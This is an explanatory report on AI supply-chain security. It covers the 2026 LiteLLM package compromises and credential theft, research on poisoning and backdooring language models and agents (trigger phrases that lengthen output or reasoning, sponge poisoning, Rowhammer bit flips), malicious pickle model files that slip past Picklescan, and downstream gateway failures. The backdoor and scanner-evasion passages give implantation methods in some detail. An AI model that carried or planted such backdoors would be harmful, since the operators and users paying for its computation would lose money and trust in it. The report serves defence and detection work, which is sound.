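McMahon traced the crash to the newly installed package and found the startup file, 34,628 bytes of encoded text. His team used Claude Code to help find the cause. He published the findings on FutureSearch's website, and the news reached Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News within an hour.

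The attackers had accidentally created a denial-of-service attack, and stole much less than they could have as a result. Without the crash, the malicious versions might have stayed available for longer. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that nobody would have noticed and the theft would still be going on, but that is probably too strong, because security companies also examine new packages and caught the October release within minutes.

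The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. Integrity360 reports that at 12:44 UTC they used a botnet to flood the GitHub discussion of the attack with spam. They then used compromised maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned" and deface some of the project's repositories.

### Quarantine and a week without releases

Accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, which would be at about 11:20 UTC. Integrity360's timeline puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48 and the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. Both accounts can be right only if PyPI blocked the packages before FutureSearch recognised the attack and then took some further step at 13:38. LiteLLM dealt with PyPI directly, so it should know the timing, but it also has an interest in reporting a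 short window. On the day of the attack, Willison described the window as "just a few hours".

According to Integrity360, the quarantine covered the whole LiteLLM project, not just the two malicious versions. While it lasted, any automated build that needed to download LiteLLM from PyPI would have failed, even if it was set to use an older, clean version. Integrity360 says the malicious versions were deleted at 15:27, and LiteLLM says they were deleted by 16:00, so the interruption may have lasted about two hours.

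Many operators run LiteLLM from a *Docker image*, a ready-made package that contains a program and everything it needs. LiteLLM says its official image was safe because its build pins dependencies and did not use the compromised PyPI packages.

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week after the attack, according to *v1.83.0*, its notes on the first release that followed. It replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old code branches and rebuilt the release pipeline. Google's Mandiant and another security company, Veria Labs, helped check the code. The reviewers found no malicious code in the main source or in the last 20 releases before the attack, so existing installations could keep running, but users had to wait for new features and fixes.

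Elsewhere in the campaign, TeamPCP also used a *wiper*, a program that erases data. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that it ran on Kubernetes machines or local computers if they appeared to be in Iran. The published descriptions of the LiteLLM malware include theft, spreading and a back door, but no wiper. However, the back door could have fetched other programs, so an infected machine was at risk of more than theft.

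### The archive of stolen files

In August, Hudson Rock, a company that analyses stolen credentials, examined a 153 GB archive from the March attack. It contained 433,909 files, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Many of the files came from *runners*, the machines that run the steps of a release pipeline. The files included cloud credentials, passwords for business software and keys for AI providers.

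Hudson Rock linked 118,829 files, or 27% of the total, to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Attackers did not necessarily break into 2,488 companies, because a large company may own several domains and an email address in a file can point to the wrong company. One file contained an address at the radio company SiriusXM, but the servers named in it belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

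The number could also be too low, because many of the remaining files have no obvious owner. Some organisations may therefore have lost credentials and have no way to find out from the archive.

CloudSEK, another security company, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500 and stressed that these were not confirmed breaches. It worked from a separate dataset, but that dataset held about 434,000 files, so both companies probably analysed the same stolen material. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the count is right.

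Many of the credentials may still have been usable. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, confirmed with several affected organisations that the data was genuine. One, which he describes as among the biggest American technology companies, told him it had replaced all its exposed credentials. He tried them, as its rules for outside researchers allowed, and almost every one still worked months after the theft.

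### October: a master key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's new pipeline fixed the weaknesses that TeamPCP had used. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes separate environments for testing and publishing, and short-lived credentials in place of stored passwords. LiteLLM also signed its Docker images so users could check where they came from. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

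The next attacker got in through a different system, LiteLLM's internal copy of the Agent Platform, its experimental product for running AI agents. On 27 May the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to that copy. It noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation. But according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), nobody cancelled the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

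The key worked for another 136 days. The attack then went through several stages:

1. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the Agent Platform and took the GitHub token with which it proposed code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
2. The attacker added code that made the project's automated pipelines reveal their secrets. This yielded similar tokens for two engineers who could manage releases.
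3. On 21 October the attacker turned off the protection on LiteLLM's release code and changed the pipeline to build from a lookalike repository. It was called Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen away from the real BerriAI/litellm.
4. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.
5. The attacker deleted the pipeline's logs, which slowed the investigation.

The attacker got past the two-person approval only because LiteLLM had loosened its release rules earlier that week. It had extended release rights beyond the account on the office laptop so that two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes to customers. Two-person approval protects a release if an attacker has one person's credentials, but this attacker had both engineers' credentials.

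LiteLLM first gave a different explanation, saying on 21 October that the attacker had probably found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. LiteLLM had seen Claude Code sometimes include a user's GitHub token in its replies, and the gateway could then record the token. The company suspected the attacker had reached the gateway through a recently patched flaw.

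On 23 October, LiteLLM (2026) replaced that explanation with the account of the master key, which it calls "the canonical source of truth", and warned that some of its earlier statements were wrong. Reports written in the first two days may still blame the logs. The details of the lookalike repository and the deleted logs also come from that early account. There is independent evidence for the repository, as the security company Socket found the repository's name in the build records of the malicious Docker image, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

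Both the March and October attacks relied on a credential that somebody knew was at risk. Before the March attack, Aqua replaced Trivy's credentials in stages, which left the intruder a way back in. Before the October attack, LiteLLM found its exposed master key but did not disable it.

### A release with a valid signature

LiteLLM wrote that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. In March, a user could have noticed that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. In October there was a matching release with clean source code, and the malicious files existed only in the finished packages.

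The attacker added three files to the package without changing LiteLLM's own code. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), shows that these files made the malware run whenever Python started, as in March. Even running pip to check for the bad version would start it again. LiteLLM therefore advised users to delete the files without starting Python, and preferably to rebuild the environment from scratch.

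The October code was better at staying hidden. According to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026), the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security found that it set a marker to stop itself from running twice at once and left a file behind so that it would not collect the same data again. The March malware lacked an effective check of this kind, so it filled the memory of McMahon's computer. A machine infected in October would probably have kept working normally.

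The malware had 16 modules for collecting different kinds of data, and it looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. One function queried a LiteLLM gateway's database for the provider keys stored there. Socket cautions that the function's presence shows what the attacker wanted but does not prove that the function worked on any particular gateway.

A second component checked a file on GitHub every hour for the address of a server from which to download and run more code. The file was empty when Socket looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address later and then run mining software or erased data on any machine that still had the component.

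### How far the October release spread

Several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but removing it everywhere took much longer.

| Where users could get 1.107.0 on 21 October | Available from (UTC) | Until | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Docker Hub, the main public store for Docker images | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |
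| GitHub's store for Docker images | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 5 minutes |

Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine three minutes earlier, at 13:20. On Docker Hub, the bad image also carried the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so operators who asked for the newest image without naming a version got the malware. Docker users were safe in March but were exposed the longest in October. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

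Wiz reports about 49,000 downloads of version 1.107.0 from PyPI. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, an estimate probably based on the same download count. Downloads are a poor measure of victims. One company's automated builds can fetch a package hundreds of times, and researchers and scanning tools also download new releases, but the count leaves out the Docker images.

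The count suggests that many users avoided the release. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 23 million downloads a week, or about 237,000 in an hour and 44 minutes. Downloads of the malicious version came to only about a fifth of that. Most other users had presumably pinned an older version or had other packages that required one, though the comparison is rough because traffic varies over the day.

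Nobody has published a count of exposed organisations for October like Hudson Rock's for March. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, according to Martin.

Wiz saw the attacker use some of the stolen credentials. They tested Amazon cloud credentials taken from pipeline runners and Kubernetes machines, and checked which AI models each account could use on Bedrock, which Wiz linked to LLMjacking. In a small number of accounts, they then listed users, roles and access keys. The owners of these accounts were victims, though none has come forward. Wiz's findings do not establish that anybody ran models on the accounts or that the owners received a larger bill.

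Testing of the stolen credentials began about four and a half hours after the theft, according to Help Net Security. Martin counts the same interval from the moment the attacker uploaded the package, which puts the start of testing by about 16:10 UTC, nearly three hours after PyPI had blocked the release. Quarantine stopped new infections but did not protect people whose credentials the attacker already had. They had until that afternoon to replace them, whereas in March, according to Williams (2026) in *AI Autopsy*, Wiz saw the first tests of stolen credentials within about 24 hours.

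LiteLLM told anyone who had installed 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to assume their credentials were stolen and to change every password and key the computer could reach. On a gateway, that includes the keys for every AI provider.

The October attacker has not been identified. Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, but the evidence of the group's involvement relates to the March attack, and GMO Flatt Security treats the October attack as a separate incident.

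## Can a model itself be poisoned to waste compute or run malicious code?

Both LiteLLM attacks put malicious code in a software package. Operators also download models or pay another company to train them, and a model can harm its operator in two ways. An attacker can choose the model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that makes up most of it, so that it does far more work than it needs to. The file that holds the weights can also contain ordinary code, which runs on the operator's machine when a program loads the file. That code can do anything the loading program can do, including steal keys, while bad weights act only through the model's computation and output.

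### Sponge poisoning

Shumailov and colleagues had to search for each sponge example, an input that makes a network use extra energy. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) moved the attack into training, so the trained network uses more energy on every input. The attacker might be a company that trains a model for a customer, or one participant in a shared training run.

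Like some sponge examples, the attack targets chips that skip multiplications by zero. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. For some of the training examples, the attacker instead minimises

prediction error − λ × E

where E approximates the number of non-zero values inside the network and λ sets how strongly to pursue them. Each internal value a contributes a² / (a² + σ) to E. With a very small σ, this is 0 if a is 0 and close to 1 otherwise, so the network gains by having many non-zero values but gains little by making them large. The choice matters. When the team rewarded large values instead, energy use hardly changed or even fell, and one network's accuracy dropped from 77% to 19%.

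The team tested two image-recognition networks on three datasets and altered 5% or 15% of the training updates. At the stronger settings, energy use on a simulated chip rose 1.22- to 1.57-fold. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and sometimes improved.

The attack can only remove the energy savings a chip gets from skipping zeros, so a chip that doesn't skip them has no savings to lose. The worst-affected network normally used 63% of the energy it would need without skipping, so its energy use could rise at most 1.6-fold, and the attack nearly reached that limit. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) applies the method to models that process sensor data and proposes defending them by pruning, which removes parts of the network.

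### One poisoned example in ten

An attacker can waste much more computation by making a language model write longer answers. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first sent seven models 125 plain requests for very long outputs, such as repeating a word 16,000 times. The models refused or stopped early, and their answers averaged under 2,000 tokens. The team attributes this limit to *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A model tends not to write much more than the longest answer it saw during fine-tuning.

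A single long example can raise the limit. OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples, so the team supplied nine ordinary ones and one whose answer repeated a phrase for 16,384 tokens, the longest output the model allowed. The attack cost less than $1. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote 16,384 tokens whenever a test prompt asked it to repeat something, regardless of how many repetitions the prompt specified. A copy fine-tuned on ten clean examples averaged 489 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, 16,384 tokens would cost 33 cents and 489 tokens would cost one cent.

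The poisoning lengthened GPT-4o's answers only when it was asked to repeat something. Poisoned examples containing a long article or long source code did not work. The attacker has to get the example into somebody else's training data, then send repetition requests to a service whose operator pays for the output.

An attacker who publishes a whole model has more control and can install a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. Gao and colleagues used a short phrase about the year 2025 as the trigger and poisoned 1% of the training examples. They removed the end-of-sequence token from the poisoned answers, which by itself had almost no effect on three of the four models. They then added a loss term that penalised the token's probability at every position. Engorgio uses a similar loss to find a prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues used theirs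 to change the model.

The table shows both versions of the attack. The quality scores, out of 10, come from GPT-4's ratings of answers to ordinary prompts.

| Model | Poisoning | Output on affected prompts (tokens) | Quality score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One example in ten | 489 → 16,384 | 9.4 → 9.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | One example in ten | 584 → 16,384 | 9.6 → 9.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 1% of examples, with trigger | 135 → 16,384 | 5.7 → 5.7 |
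| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 1% of examples, with trigger | 117 → 13,658 | 6.3 → 6.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 1% of examples, with trigger | 153 → 15,566 | 6.6 → 6.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1% of examples, with trigger | 125 → 16,384 | 6.4 → 6.3 |

The same trigger worked on small agents. Coding agents wrote programs that never finish, agents with access to an operating system ran a command that waits for more than a day, and shopping agents kept trying to buy a product whose purchase button was broken. The attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of triggered tests. The operating-system and shopping agents were trained on data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned, a share that a buyer of the data would be much more likely to notice than 1%.

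### Reasoning that lengthens on a trigger

The models that Gao and colleagues poisoned produce text that obviously never ends. Two later backdoors instead lengthen the model's reasoning and aim to leave the answer correct. OverThink does the same with decoys in web pages.

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose strength an attacker can adjust. The trigger is a rare keyword, and each repetition makes the model add another round of unnecessary checking. They fine-tuned five reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 clean examples, 100 with the keyword once and 100 with it twice. Another language model wrote the extra checking steps. In a separate test, 20 poisoned examples for each number of repetitions were enough to implant the backdoor, and models also reasoned longer when the keyword appeared four times, although they had seen it at most three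 times in training.

The table shows average output tokens and accuracy on 100 questions per dataset for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. CoT-Flan contains common-sense and logic questions.

| Dataset | No keyword | Keyword once | Keyword twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 136 tokens, 86% correct | 322 tokens, 82% | 417 tokens, 85% |
| MATH-500 | 243 tokens, 46% correct | 680 tokens, 69% | 871 tokens, 76% |
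| CoT-Flan | 66 tokens, 84% correct | 199 tokens, 80% | 281 tokens, 84% |

On MATH-500 the backdoor made the model much more accurate, probably because some of the extra checking was useful, so users would have little reason to complain. The harm is also small, since the largest average increase on any model was about 650 tokens, or 1.3 cents at Opus 5.5's price. The increase looks larger as a multiple because fine-tuning on short examples had made these reasoning models write very little. Neither an instruction to answer concisely nor further fine-tuning on 100 clean examples stopped the attack.

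In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed to make models reason for much longer. They fine-tuned six models on 500 examples, 150 of them poisoned. The trigger is an oddly formal request to re-examine one's reasoning, and the poisoned examples put a long, fluent but empty passage before the real solution. GPT-4o wrote this passage and repeatedly revised it to resemble ordinary reasoning.

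The longer of two filler passages made reasoning 11 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the trigger lengthened a typical answer from about 300 tokens, which took 5 to 10 seconds, to about 10,000 tokens, which took 3 to 5 minutes.

BadThink's evidence that answers stay correct is much weaker. Each test used only 15 questions, so one wrong answer moves accuracy by nearly 7 points, and runs considered outliers were removed. The paper defines the change in accuracy as the clean model's score minus the triggered model's, so a negative number should mean an improvement. Two of the smaller models have changes of −82 and −86 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Read literally, the trigger improved their scores by more than 80 points, which would mean they got fewer than one question in five right before the attack. If the sign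 is the wrong way round, the trigger lowered their accuracy by that much. The claim is more believable for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, whose accuracy changed by less than 8 points in the main results.

### One changed bit in memory

An attacker can also alter a model after the operator has loaded a clean copy. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who rents space on the victim's physical server and knows the model's weights. The attacker uses *Rowhammer*, a known hardware attack that reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or back.

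Flipping random bits in a language model tends to produce errors or gibberish. BitHydra flips bits only in the weights used to score the end-of-sequence token. At each step, the model multiplies these weights by its internal state and sums the products to get the token's score. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, so their probabilities relative to one another do not change, but the model becomes much less likely to stop. One bit can be enough, partly because flipping the most significant bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by half its possible range.

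The team tested ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters on 100 ordinary prompts, with output capped at 2,048 tokens. Flipping one to four bits made 90% to 100% of the answers reach the cap. In Llama 3 8B, a single flipped bit raised the average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. Every user of the model gets longer answers, and the attacker never has to send a prompt. But users would see answers continue past their natural end, and in several cases the extra text exposed the operator's hidden instructions.

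Yan and colleagues assume, based on earlier hardware research, that an attacker can flip exactly the right bits on a real server. A company that runs its model on unshared machines is not exposed to this attacker. On a shared machine, checking the model file would not reveal the attack, because the file on disk is intact. Restarting the model may not help either, since the operating system can reload the altered copy from memory.

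### Why accuracy tests miss these attacks

An accuracy test checks whether a model's answers are correct and does not measure how many tokens or how much time the model used. The test is also very unlikely to contain the trigger. A buyer who ran a standard benchmark on Gao and colleagues' backdoored LLaMA-2-7B would see normal scores.

A better test runs the same prompts through the suspect model and a trusted version, and compares output length, running time and energy as well as accuracy. This would expose BitHydra immediately. It could also expose sponge poisoning, but only if the trusted version is a cleanly trained network of the same design. Cinà and colleagues found that clean networks varied from 63% to 77% of full energy use, so a buyer cannot know in advance what is normal.

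This comparison misses a backdoor unless the prompts include the trigger. Without it, the backdoored LLaMA-2-7B averaged 133 tokens and the clean version 129. Operators therefore also need to watch token counts while the model is in use. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for phrases that coincide with unusually long outputs, and comparing a prompt with a paraphrase of it. Rewording would probably remove a trigger that depends on exact words and so shorten the output, while a hard question would still get a long answer. BadReasoner would be difficult to catch by output length, because 417 tokens for an easy question is well within the range of normal answers.

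All of these weight-level attacks come from experiments, and apparently none has been publicly reported in a model that people download. Few operators probably run such comparisons, so a mild backdoor could go unnoticed, though one that made every triggered answer run to 16,384 tokens would be harder to miss.

### Model files that run code

Attackers have used malicious model files in practice, and MITRE labels the technique "Realized". Many models, especially older ones, come in a format based on *pickle*, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function available to Python, including one that runs system commands. These instructions run when a program loads the file, before anyone queries the model.

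PyTorch relied on pickle for years. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function has blocked arbitrary calls unless the user turns the protection off. Formats that store only numbers don't allow such calls. Some models also come with separate Python scripts, which loading software may run with the user's permission.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Loading them opened a connection that let the attacker send commands to the victim's machine.

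Hugging Face's scanning tool, Picklescan, had not flagged either file. The attacker had put the malicious instructions at the start of each file and left the rest broken. Picklescan stopped with an error, but Python carries out instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the broken part. The files also used an unusual type of compression that PyTorch's normal loading function could not open, so an ordinary user would probably not have triggered them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day.

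In December 2025 JFrog disclosed three more ways to get a malicious model past Picklescan. One needed only a misleading file extension, and another used a damaged archive that PyTorch could read but Picklescan could not. Picklescan's developers had already fixed all three in version 0.0.31, but operators who scan models with an older version are still exposed.

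## What fails downstream when an AI service or library is hit?

Most people who lose work when an AI service or library fails run software that depends on it and are not the attacker's target. The damage reaches them through timeouts, retries, shared quotas and failed installations. Much of the best evidence on how this happens comes from accidents, because companies tend to explain their own bugs in more detail than attacks.

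### From a slow answer to no answer

A program that calls a model usually sets a *timeout*, a limit on how long it will wait. If the limit is 60 seconds and an overloaded service takes 90 to respond, every call fails even though the service is still running. The caller may also have to pay for whatever the model generated before the connection closed.

Many programs retry when a request to an AI service fails. With three retries, one request can become four. If an AI gateway sits between the application and the service and also retries each attempt three times, one request can become 16. The extra requests arrive when the service has the least capacity to handle them, so a slowdown can outlast its cause.

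One busy agent can lock out the other applications on the same provider account, and so can an attacker with a stolen API key. If the provider counts every input token towards a limit of 2 million a minute, an agent that re-reads a 200,000-token conversation ten times a minute uses the whole quota. Losing access to the model partway through a task can also lead an agent to repeat an action. If it has already issued a refund but not recorded it, restarting the task could issue a second one.

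The gateway's supporting software can start the same chain of failures. LiteLLM uses Redis, a fast in-memory database, to track spending and enforce rate limits. *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures* (Jaffer, 2026) explains that a slow Redis does more damage than a failed one. If Redis is down, the gateway gets an error at once and turns to Postgres, its main database. If Redis is slow, each request's check waits 20 to 30 seconds before timing out. At 10 requests a second, the number of checks waiting in one copy of the gateway would soon rise from almost none to 300. When they time out, they all move to Postgres together.

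In Jaffer's example, which does not describe a particular outage, 100 copies of the gateway send Postgres 100 times its normal load. Postgres fails, and the gateway fails with it. LiteLLM's remedy is a *circuit breaker*, which stops the gateway from calling Redis after five failures in a row and lets one request test Redis again 60 seconds later.

### A frozen gateway and a 61 GB process

LiteLLM's accidental outages in 2026 show how small faults can take down a gateway and everything behind it.

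In April the trouble began when a customer's Postgres database briefly stopped responding, according to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026). The gateway needs that database to check its users' keys, so it tried to reconnect:

1. The gateway told the helper program that managed the old connection to shut down, and waited for it to finish.
2. The helper was itself waiting for the unresponsive database, so the shutdown took 30 to 120 seconds.
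3. The gateway handles many requests in turn on a single thread. The code that waited for the helper never gave up its turn, so every other request stopped too. A safety timeout did not help because it also needed a turn to run.
4. Kubernetes regularly asks each program whether it is alive. The gateway's reply did not depend on the database, but it did need a turn.
5. Kubernetes received no reply, concluded that the gateway was dead and killed it.

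LiteLLM reproduced the fault with an artificially slow shutdown. The health check took over 10 seconds before the fix and at most 53 milliseconds after it. The fix tells the helper to stop, waits half a second without blocking other requests, and kills the helper if it is still running.

An attacker would have to make the database unresponsive to reproduce the April outage. LiteLLM lists accidental causes such as network faults and a brief CPU shortage on the database machine. An outsider usually cannot reach that machine. Someone with a gateway key might be able to overload it with requests that each need a database lookup, but LiteLLM reports no such case, and a prompt alone would not be enough.

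The September outage involved the gateway's records of failed calls. Version 1.100.0 began passing each record through a function that hides credentials. The function copied everything the record referred to, including the list of earlier records, so each new record contained a copy of all the previous ones. The total roughly doubled with every retry. If the first record took 1 kB, 20 retries would produce about 1 GB and 26 about 67 GB.

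LiteLLM says the incident required two faults at the same time. The customer's model provider kept failing, which caused the retries, and Redis was unreachable, which made the gateway write the whole growing record to its log after every request. Between 7 and 9 September, one process reached 61 GB of memory. By the customer's count, the operating system killed gateway processes dozens of times. Users received thousands of error pages, and tens of thousands of requests ended because the caller gave up waiting. The circuit breaker for Redis had been on by default for months, but it limits only the time spent waiting for Redis, not the size of a log entry.

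According to the release notes for LiteLLM *v1.100.1*, the threshold was lower. Either a failing provider or a failing Redis was enough, and the failures could come from different users because all requests added to one shared list. Gateways commonly retry when a provider refuses a request because the quota is used up, and TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, includes that error in its default retry list. Anyone who could exhaust the victim's quota could therefore cause retries. That might have been enough to crash version 1.100.0 if the release notes are right, but if the incident report is right, the attacker would also have had to cut off Redis, which normally sits on a private network. Either way, the attack would work only on gateways without the fix.

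LiteLLM had merged the fix on 3 September, but left it out of version 1.100.0, which it declared stable two days later.

### Faults that appear only on the bill

In July, costs rose even though every request succeeded. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) traces the problem to late May, when Claude Code began inserting system messages mid-conversation. Older models rejected these messages, so a customer wrote a patch that moved them all to the top of the conversation. LiteLLM included the patch in version 1.91.0 on 4 July.

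Claude Code added a new system message about every three turns, and the patch put each one at the top of the conversation. The prompt-caching discount applies only when the beginning of the conversation is unchanged, so the provider charged again for processing the rest. The share of input read from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and the affected teams' daily spending rose two to three times.

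The prices that Wang and colleagues give make it possible to check this. At the time, reading a token from the cache cost a tenth of the normal input price, and storing one for five minutes cost 1.25 times the normal price. If every token that misses the cache gets stored, the average input token costs

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215

of the normal price at a 90% hit rate, 0.73 at 45% and 0.96 at 25%. Input therefore became 3.4 to 4.5 times as expensive. Total spending rose less because the price of output stayed the same.

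The customer noticed the higher bill on 6 July, and LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. LiteLLM had tested the patch with single requests, which cannot reveal a problem that appears only in later turns, and its monitoring did not measure cache use.

An attacker could aim for the same effect by changing something near the start of a victim's conversations. Tool descriptions come before the messages, so a malicious MCP server might do this by repeatedly rewording its descriptions, if the agent reloads them during a session. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this. The damage would be limited because the attacker can only take away a discount. Under the same assumptions, losing the cache completely would make input 5.8 times as expensive, far below the multiples long-output attacks reach.

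A different LiteLLM upgrade broke a company's customer billing. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes how the research-agent company labelled every model call, then added up the costs later to charge its users. On 4 June it installed a version that removed these labels by default, as a security measure to stop users from charging their spending to another team. The models kept working and the providers kept charging FutureSearch, but its customers paid almost nothing for six and a half days. In the last 24 hours before an engineer noticed, the company served 74,636 requests that cost it $1,508. Users' balances did not fall, so anybody who noticed could have kept running research at the company's expense.

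FutureSearch had alerts for spending that rose too quickly, but not for spending that dropped to zero. It also attributes part of the mistake to the March attack, which one of its researchers had discovered. The company had become wary of new LiteLLM releases and stayed a version or two behind, so it chose an older release although a newer one had already removed the fault.

Performance can also drop without an error. According to LiteLLM, Pfizer's gateway lost about 48% of its throughput after a LiteLLM upgrade exposed an old Redis configuration bug, and the application logs recorded no failed requests.

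### Builds that stop when a package disappears

PyPI's quarantine of LiteLLM on 24 March broke one developer's build. In *Deployment Build Error*, a post on the support forum of the hosting service Railway, wendyrachel (2026) reported that a build pinned to version 1.82.0 had worked a few hours earlier but now failed because the installer found no versions of LiteLLM. Another user suggested 1.82.6, the last clean release, but that failed too. The build worked again once PyPI restored the package.

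Pinning had kept the malicious code out of that build, but it did not guarantee that PyPI would deliver the file. In May, PyPI also quarantined the entire mistralai project, according to LiteLLM. A quarantine does not affect a service that is already running, but it prevents a company from installing the package to deploy a repair or start more machines, unless the company has kept its own copy.

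Projects that never mention LiteLLM can be affected in the same way. Apache Airflow (2026), which makes software for scheduling data-processing jobs, warned its users that they might have received LiteLLM through an optional part of a Google Cloud package. Integrity360 lists CrewAI, DSPy, MLflow and OpenHands among the AI tools that depend on LiteLLM. An attacker can therefore stop builds without a payload that breaks anything. If the registry notices a malicious release, its response stops the builds.

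### Mercor and its clients

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. It was the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data.

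The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that hackers stole about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and identity documents, according to court filings and the hackers' claims. The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's clients select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

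Some of the harm then fell on people who had never used LiteLLM. Contractors on Meta projects reportedly could not log hours during the pause, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Their work stopped because Meta no longer trusted the company that employed them, not because the attackers had disabled any system they needed.

By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits and a Meta spokesperson had confirmed the pause, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims. In July the company was still in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value the previous October, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). According to that article's headline, though, the breach "cost it Meta".

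It is less clear how many other organisations the LiteLLM attack reached. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that 95% of the roughly 2,500 organisations linked to the stolen files had been exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on PyPI. It describes those versions as the end of a five-day collection run. The malicious release of the Trivy scanner came out five days before LiteLLM's, so most of these organisations probably lost their credentials through Trivy. SOCRadar is a security vendor and its analysis needs confirmation, but it makes 2,500 a poor estimate of LiteLLM's victims. The Next Web reports that the EU's cybersecurity service attributed a breach at the European Commission to the Trivy attack.

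### Large outages and what fallback can do

The largest outages affecting AI services in 2025 began outside the AI companies. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the system that updates network addresses for an Amazon database disrupted much of Amazon's cloud region in Virginia. It affected the AI search engine Perplexity, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website. On 18 November an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare that filters automated traffic. Many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with the models. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a very large DDoS attack.

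A company can prepare for the loss of a provider by configuring *fallback*, in which the gateway sends a failed request to another model. This works well when one provider has a fault, another has spare capacity and the task does not depend on a particular model. It does not help if the gateway is down or if both providers depend on the same cloud region or traffic filter.

Spare capacity can also run out. Suppose three providers serve 40%, 30% and 30% of traffic, and each is using 78% of its capacity. If the largest fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, traffic to each of those rises by two-thirds, to 130% of its capacity. Automatic fallback makes this worse, because everyone switches within seconds. A customer who switched between ChatGPT, Claude and Grok during the outages of 3 September 2026 could have run into a second failure.

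Conversations are harder to move to a backup service than single questions. OpenAI returns some of a model's reasoning in encrypted form for use in later turns, and only the organisation that created it can use it again. In February 2026 LiteLLM found that its gateway was sending follow-up requests to a deployment under another organisation's key, where they failed, though first requests were unaffected. A backup account for the same model can therefore accept new conversations but break the ones in progress. In a similar LiteLLM fault that month, Claude Code was sending optional settings that Anthropic accepted but that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rejected when they hosted the same models.

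A conversation that does move loses its cache. Cached text on Claude Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal input price, compared with a tenth in the July incident. Reading a 200,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5 costs 4 cents from the cache and 80 cents without it, and the higher price would apply to every open conversation at the moment of the switch.

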